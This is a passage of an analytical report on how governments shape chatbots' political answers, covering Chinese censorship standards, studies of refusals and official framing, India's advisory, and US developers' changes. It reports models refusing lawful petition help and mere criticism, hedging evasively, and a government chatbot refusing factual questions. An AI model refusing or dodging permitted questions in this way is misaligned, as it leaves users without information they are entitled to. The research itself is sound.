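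Existing proposals mostly address social media. Senator Rand Paul's Free Speech Protection Act, first introduced in 2023, would let people sue over federal efforts to censor lawful speech online. Senator Ted Cruz announced plans for a similar bill, the JAWBONE Act, in October 2025. Neither appears to have become law. To cover chatbots properly, a bill would have to address pressure on a company to change its own model's answers, as well as pressure to remove what users post. It would also have to name the president. Courts don't treat him as an agency under the main law on challenging agency decisions, so a right to sue "agencies" might not cover a post like Trump's.

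## What happens to models where the state can dictate their viewpoint?

The Chinese government allows companies to release a chatbot only if its political answers are acceptable, whereas American companies can go to court over official pressure on their chatbots' answers.

### From "core socialist values" to a pass mark

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).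 *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

An engineer can't build a product from a phrase like "core socialist values", so a standards committee spelled it out. In March 2024 it published TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes as the yardstick for the Article 17 assessment. A fuller national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight of them count as violations of core socialist values, and they range from inciting separatism to pornography. The company builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly,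 and has to pass a test on each:

| Type of question | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out a risky answer | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model can't pass by avoiding politics. The third question bank must include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", and a model that refuses to answer more than 15 of 300 questions fails. The company therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers, which is closer to compelled speech than to censorship.

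An output filter won't help a model pass the 90% test either, because the test applies to what the model writes before any other processing. This pushes companies to build the restrictions in during training. The standard also bars them from pretraining on a data source if a sample shows that more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. Officials do enforce some of the standard. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive content.

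### Refusals and falsehoods

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

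The difference in accuracy was smaller. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8.3%, were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. Most of the models date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

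*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by the US standards agency NIST in September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that, on one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

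NIST has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare. Its announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates" and calls the Chinese models "adversary AI". That is a reason to be careful with the comparison between countries, but NIST's stake can't easily explain why the same model scores differently in different languages. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, another Chinese model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

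*Controlling information in the age of AI* did not find this gap. It put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese chatbots and got nearly identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. This may be because the chatbots had filters that NIST's copies of the models lacked, but nobody has tested that explanation.

### Regulation or training data?

Chinese models learn from text that censors have already cleaned, so they might avoid a subject even if no regulator had ever looked at them. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's home region affects its training data, its languages and its moderation rules all at once, which makes them hard to separate. Pan and Xu tried three ways:

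- They asked the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the whole cause, the Chinese models should behave much more like American ones in English. They did refuse less, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.
- They looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese models refused these far less often, so general caution or weaker technology can't explain everything.
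- They compared release dates. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the Interim Measures, refused least. But it also came out of a university, which may be the real reason.

The second test is weaker than it looks. Pan and Xu confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about it, but Chinese training text is also plentiful on those topics. The English results are better evidence. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

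In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They varied the setting between China, a foreign democracy and a fictional country, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four current Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of the fictional ones. Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

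The refusals also depended on whether the user wanted to organise other people. Even for requests that supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 24% for stating an opinion to 54% for mobilising others. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, and also refused 42% of requests that merely criticised a government. When Liu's team asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four could tell criticism from mobilisation 95% of the time. One possible reason they still refused criticism is that a developer has more to fear from an answer that angers the regulator than from an unnecessary refusal.

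The American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, although no Chinese regulator approves them. Some of the Chinese models' sensitivity could therefore have the same cause as the American models' refusals, whether that is concern for users in China or the way training text describes protest there. Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of political requests with refusals of other harmful ones. In that comparison, the difference between Chinese and American models was small enough to be due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

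Counting refusals can also miss many evasive answers. In Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers hedged or redirected the user without refusing or helping, compared with only 2% in English.

### Running and retraining the models abroad

DeepSeek publishes the weights, or parameters, of its R1 model, so anyone can run it on their own computers. The Interim Measures govern services to the mainland public, so they don't obviously require restrictions in a file that foreigners download, but R1 has them anyway. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected questions on sensitive Chinese topics, removed any that other companies' models treated as harmful, and kept 10,030 that R1 censored even when run privately. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual visible reasoning and, instead of refusing, gave a stock pro-government answer, for example that Taiwan has belonged to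 China since ancient times.

The team kept only questions that R1 censored, so the number doesn't show how often R1 censors questions. The filtering was still useful, because a researcher using an earlier public test set could easily have mistaken ordinary safety training for censorship. An OpenAI model also refused about 83% of that set's 1,156 prompts about China, mostly because the prompts asked for something dangerous.

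DeepSeek's own app also has filters on its servers that interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Running the weights elsewhere avoids these filters, but the effects of training remain. Outside groups have modified the model to change those effects too. One removed the parameters most closely tied to censorship and reported that the resulting model answered sensitive questions without refusing and did about as well as before on standard tests.

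Slant seems harder to remove than refusals. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found official Chinese framing in all ten. The framing survived in "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek, which answered the forbidden questions but still presented the facts as the party would. The study is qualitative, so it gives no rates. It was funded by a Swedish government agency that counters foreign influence. But the number of people affected could be large. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 39% of the adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

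The restrictions can also spread without anyone copying the weights. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's censorship passes to models trained this way.

### State media in other countries' models

A government can influence a foreign company's model without regulating it, by filling the web with text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gathered about 730,000 news items that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is only 1.64% of the total but 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Up to 24% of the documents that mention certain leaders and institutions matched. Only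 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

To test the effect of such text, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an American model, on three kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

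Llama 2 is small and had seen little Chinese, so its answers were probably easier to shift than a commercial model's. To study commercial models, Waight and colleagues had to rely on comparing answers to prompts in different languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about Chinese politics, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose each answer equally often.

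Chinese speakers might simply write more warmly about China, whatever the state does. But in a comparison of 37 countries whose languages are mostly not shared with other countries, models praised governments more in the local language where the press was less free. This makes the state's role more plausible, though it is only a correlation. Messing, one of the team, repeated the main tests on current models in 2026 and found the same pattern. Of the nine models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

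State media should affect models most in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Some developers now filter out state propaganda, though filtering it and keeping it are both political choices. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that a European model's developers removed Russian propaganda, arguing that Russian law has suppressed opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights and made web text one-sided.

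### India's advisory

Google acted within days of a complaint from the government of India, a country with competitive elections and courts that can strike down laws. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist, but it was more guarded about Donald Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said publicly that the answer broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

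On March 1, weeks before a general election, the technology ministry sent platforms an advisory telling them to make sure their AI models did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. Platforms also had to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users, and report back within 15 days. Indian start-ups and foreign investors objected, and Chandrasekhar said the permission rule applied only to large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission and reporting requirements, kept the language on bias and elections, and asked companies to label unreliable models.

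On March 12, Google announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India. Google had announced similar limits for the 2024 elections in December 2023, before anyone asked about Modi, though the ministry's pressure may have affected the timing or breadth of the restrictions in India. The fix to the Modi answer is better evidence of government influence, since it directly followed the minister's complaint. In both cases, Google made Gemini say less rather than give a more balanced answer.

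### What a court would change

The Chinese evidence comes from companies that cannot refuse the state's demands. A developer there needs approval before release, and no court will strike down the Interim Measures for violating free speech. An American developer could ask a judge to block a similar law and, after *Moody*, would probably win. The Chinese results therefore show roughly how much control a determined state can get over a model's viewpoint, but not how much an American official would get from a purchase condition or an angry letter. They also combine the effects of approval rules, data controls and decades of censorship, and nobody has measured these effects separately.

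India is a closer comparison, and its courts sometimes stop the government. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that let a government unit label online statements about government business as false. But India's constitution allows "reasonable restrictions" on speech on grounds including public order, which lets officials restrict more speech than the First Amendment does. Google fixed the Modi answer without going to court, so no judge considered whether the minister's complaint was lawful. The ministry withdrew its permission rule because of industry complaints, not a court ruling.

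## What have companies and agencies changed under US pressure?

Google corrected Gemini's answer about Modi soon after an Indian minister complained about it, so the cause is fairly clear. American cases are harder to interpret. Developers have announced many changes to how their chatbots handle politics, but attributing a change to US pressure also requires evidence that the answers changed and that officials were the cause.

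### What the companies announced

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all revised their approach to political answers before Trump signed his order on July 23, 2025.

Anthropic has trained Claude on written character traits since early 2024, rewarding answers that come closer to them. These traits include answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and respecting traditional values alongside progressive ones. The company began reporting bias tests for its models in February 2025, and by that November it had added political rules to Claude's system prompt. Under these rules, Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would accept. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow them. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*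 (April 2026) added that three outside organisations were helping to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The first version, in May 2024, already required them to take an objective point of view and not to try to change anyone's mind. In February 2025, about three weeks after Trump took office, OpenAI revised it to put more weight on intellectual freedom and to forbid steering users towards an agenda. The company denied that it was trying to please the new administration. Its bias test followed in October. OpenAI excluded answers that use web search because separate systems find and select the sources. A slant in the choice of sources would therefore not affect the score.

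Google at first limited Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections in the United States, as it did in India. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a Washington Post analysis that found Gemini more recently giving both sides of political questions.

Meta made the most openly political statement when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and blamed the text available on the internet. It said it wanted Llama to understand and articulate both sides, and reported that Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. In August 2025, two weeks after Trump's order, Meta took on the conservative activist Robby Starbuck as an adviser on political bias. The appointment was part of a legal settlement, so the order may not have prompted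 it. Starbuck had sued Meta for defamation because its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol.

xAI changed Grok's instructions in early July 2025, and its owner's part in such changes is unusually visible. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a user asking Grok that month to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The version released the next day named low birth rates instead.

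Trump's July 2025 order cannot have caused changes that came before it, but earlier political pressure could have. The row over Gemini's images, Trump's election victory and Jim Jordan's inquiry all preceded the order, so July 2025 is a poor dividing line between periods with and without pressure.

### What outside tests found

The Brookings researchers repeated a test that Rozado ran in 2024, using the same wording. They gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asked each question three times in new chats, and kept the most common answer. The mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered, and the researchers found no meaningful shift to the right except in Grok. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass Test, but a Pew Research Center quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

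The clearest other change was that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused far more of the quiz questions than Sonnet 4 had. It sometimes said it was choosing an option arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. These results are weak evidence that pressure had no effect, because some of the models were already on sale when Trump signed the order and three answers per question are too few to detect a small shift.

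ChatGPT had also begun to move right well before the order. In February 2025, Euronews (2025) reported on *“Turning right”?*, a Chinese study that gave several versions of ChatGPT the Political Compass Test. Across more than 3,000 tests, newer versions were still left-libertarian but significantly further right than older ones. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* gives two possible explanations: side effects of training that developers neither intended nor understand, and adaptation to users' own views. GPT-3.5 had more users than GPT-4 and shifted more, which seems to support the second explanation. But the number of users alone explains little, because a released model doesn't learn from its conversations unless the company retrains it on them.

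Whatever caused the earlier drift, a similar one after July 2025 could be a continuation of it. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) write in *Same Model, Different Politics?* that studies of drift typically assume the language of the test makes no difference. They checked this assumption by running the whole questionnaire in both English and Spanish.

*Changing Tunes* tracked how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered the same 200 questions on 12 political topics each week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version, and the models hedged more over time. The timing suggests that something in development changed, but that could have been a deliberate political adjustment or new training data. The questions also came from real changes in regulation, so some answers may have moved because the facts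 changed.

If companies were responding to a common demand for neutrality, their newer models should treat the two political sides more evenly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check because it gave successive releases the same test. It paired subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked each model to describe how good or how bad each subject is. Another model, GPT-5.5, then scored how evenly the two answers were framed and how helpful each was. The table compares the latest models tested with models released around the time of the order, too early for it to have had much influence on their training.

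| Developer | Models compared | Even framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | 42.6% to 38.0% | 86.8% to 76.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.7 | 29.8% to 39.3% | 59.0% to 64.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 40.2% to 40.5% | 85.3% to 72.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 | 26.8% to 25.2% | 74.2% to 71.5% |

Only Anthropic's models clearly improved on both measures. Scores varied more between releases than a comparison of the first and last models suggests. OpenAI's helpfulness score fell to 50.8% with GPT-5.2 and then recovered, while xAI's score for even framing rose to 47.4% with Grok 4.1 Fast and then fell again.

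A difference of a few points between these figures means little, because Grok 4.1 Fast scored 18% for even framing under one wording of the request and 71% under another. The choice of test also matters, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness. Like Anthropic's scores, these figures don't measure which side a model favours, so a shift to the right might not show up in them. Still, Phan and colleagues' results give no sign of an industry-wide move towards even treatment.

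A model's refusals can change much faster than its political lean. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that regularly sends the same requests about social issues to several models. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

Metaxa and Engler, who work on AI Watchman, also report two sudden, unannounced changes. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 appeared to refuse more requests about Israel. A month later, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion, then returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler suggest that company policy may explain such changes but say their data can't prove it. A reversal within a week would fit a change to a filter or system prompt better than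 retraining.

A company can also change which users get an answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, using simulated users with different political identities. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to either the opening question or the first message pressing it for one. The two releases differed in which users they answered, a change that an average over all users could hide. In the July conversations, Grok was also the only system whose answers on gun control mirrored the user's stated identity on abortion.

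### Was government pressure the cause?

Anthropic is the most instructive case because it was under direct political attack when it published its rules. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had publicly accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) set the announcement against that background. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the time responding to what he called "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims". Fortune corrected the article, which had misdescribed when and why the training began. Pressure may well have influenced when Anthropic published its rules and how prominently, but it does not explain well why the company began the training more than a year before the order.

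Causes other than government pressure could have produced the same changes. A company that wants customers from both parties has a commercial reason to avoid annoying either, and in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, users trusted answers more when they were more neutral. Musk's views are enough to explain Grok's shift, especially since xAI made its best-known changes before the order. New training data, or training for unrelated skills, can also shift a model's political answers without anyone intending it.

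It is also unclear whether US pressure caused the increase in hedging and refusals. A cautious company might hedge to avoid complaints from officials, but it might equally do so to avoid complaints from users. Trump's order doesn't ask for refusals, and a model that won't answer a factual question hardly meets the order's truth-seeking requirement.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether any agency has rejected a model or ended a contract under the neutrality rules. Merve Hickok had found no sign of penalties by March 2026, and the General Services Administration's contract clause became mandatory only on October 19. An agency that turns down a bid normally explains its reasons only to the bidder. The Pentagon did exclude Anthropic, but not over Claude's political answers. The rules could have an effect even without known penalties, since companies may change a model to avoid a dispute,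 much as *The View* booked fewer candidates before the FCC had ruled against it.

### The America.gov chatbot

On September 29, 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions using about 29,000 government websites. The White House's National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration runs it, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026). The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

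Some of the first answers from the America.gov chatbot contradicted the president. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) describes the Associated Press's test of it. The chatbot replied that official sources did not show widespread fraud that changed the result of the 2020 election, and it attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. Asked about Trump running in 2028, it answered that the Constitution forbids electing anyone president more than twice and that he had already won twice.

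The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the 2020 election, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

The next day the chatbot declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election, saying that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst in the country's history, citing official price data.

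The refusals were also inconsistent. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that the chatbot refused to answer at about 9:15 that morning, while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was again giving Lotz answers like those from the launch, including that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii.

Nobody has established why. Fortune's headline on Weissert's article blamed the White House, but the reporting doesn't identify who made a change or what it was. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested three harmless explanations to Lotz:

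- A factual question about a charged subject may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so it answers or refuses partly by chance.
- Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently.
- The site may reuse stored answers, which it says it can keep for up to two hours.

Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the site's guardrails could also be aligning its answers with what the president or his party wants. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer questions about the guardrails. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated with accurate information.

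Nesting's explanations account well for two colleagues getting different answers on the same morning, but less well for refusals appearing within hours of the launch on the same subjects that had just made news. A new instruction or filter would fit that timing better. But an official could have added it to keep a chatbot about public services on topic, rather than to protect Trump. The unchanged answer on inflation is also some evidence against a thorough effort to stop the site contradicting him. A dated record of the site's instructions and filters would probably show whether someone intervened.

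Users probably couldn't challenge such an intervention, because the site's answers are likely to count as government speech. The episode also provides little evidence of how companies respond to pressure over their own chatbots.

### How a study could isolate the effect of pressure

To tell whether a model changed under US pressure, researchers first need records of its answers from before the pressure began. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues note in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that companies often update commercial models without telling users, while most studies test a single version once. Researchers can still download and test Llama 3.3, but they can study last year's ChatGPT only through answers that someone saved. Metaxa and Engler therefore propose asking the same questions every day or week and keeping all the answers.

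Testers should also run the tests with and without the company's system prompt, where the company allows it, to distinguish prompt edits from retraining. They should record accuracy and refusals as well as political lean, and ask each question many times so that they don't mistake random variation for a real change.

A simple before-and-after comparison would still mix the effect of pressure with trends that were already under way. One remedy is to compare answers that officials have targeted with similar answers that they have not:

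Effect of pressure = change in targeted answers − change in comparison answers

In an invented example, 20% of a model's answers about race and sex, which Trump's order names, leaned left before the order and 12% did afterwards. Over the same period, the left-leaning share of its answers about rent control fell from 20% to 17%. The first share fell by 8 points and the second by 3, so the order's estimated effect is a 5-point fall.

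The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the order. Researchers could check this by seeing whether the two moved together across several earlier releases. Training effects also tend to spread between topics, and if the order's effect reached rent control, the calculation would understate that effect.

Comparing companies that sell to the US government with companies that don't would avoid that problem but create others. There are few leading developers, and each releases only a few major models a year, so researchers could easily mistake one company's unrelated decision for an effect of government policy. Developers without federal customers may also train their models on answers from the models of developers that have them.

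Even a well-designed comparison could not separate the effect of an official's threat from that of a company's own guess about what customers wanted after the 2024 election, if both favored the same changes at the same time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) likewise does not establish whether changes in its models' answers came from updates, guardrails or outside events. Separating a threat from a commercial guess would take internal records, such as dated changes to rating guidelines and messages explaining them. Companies rarely publish these records, but courts and congressional committees can demand them.
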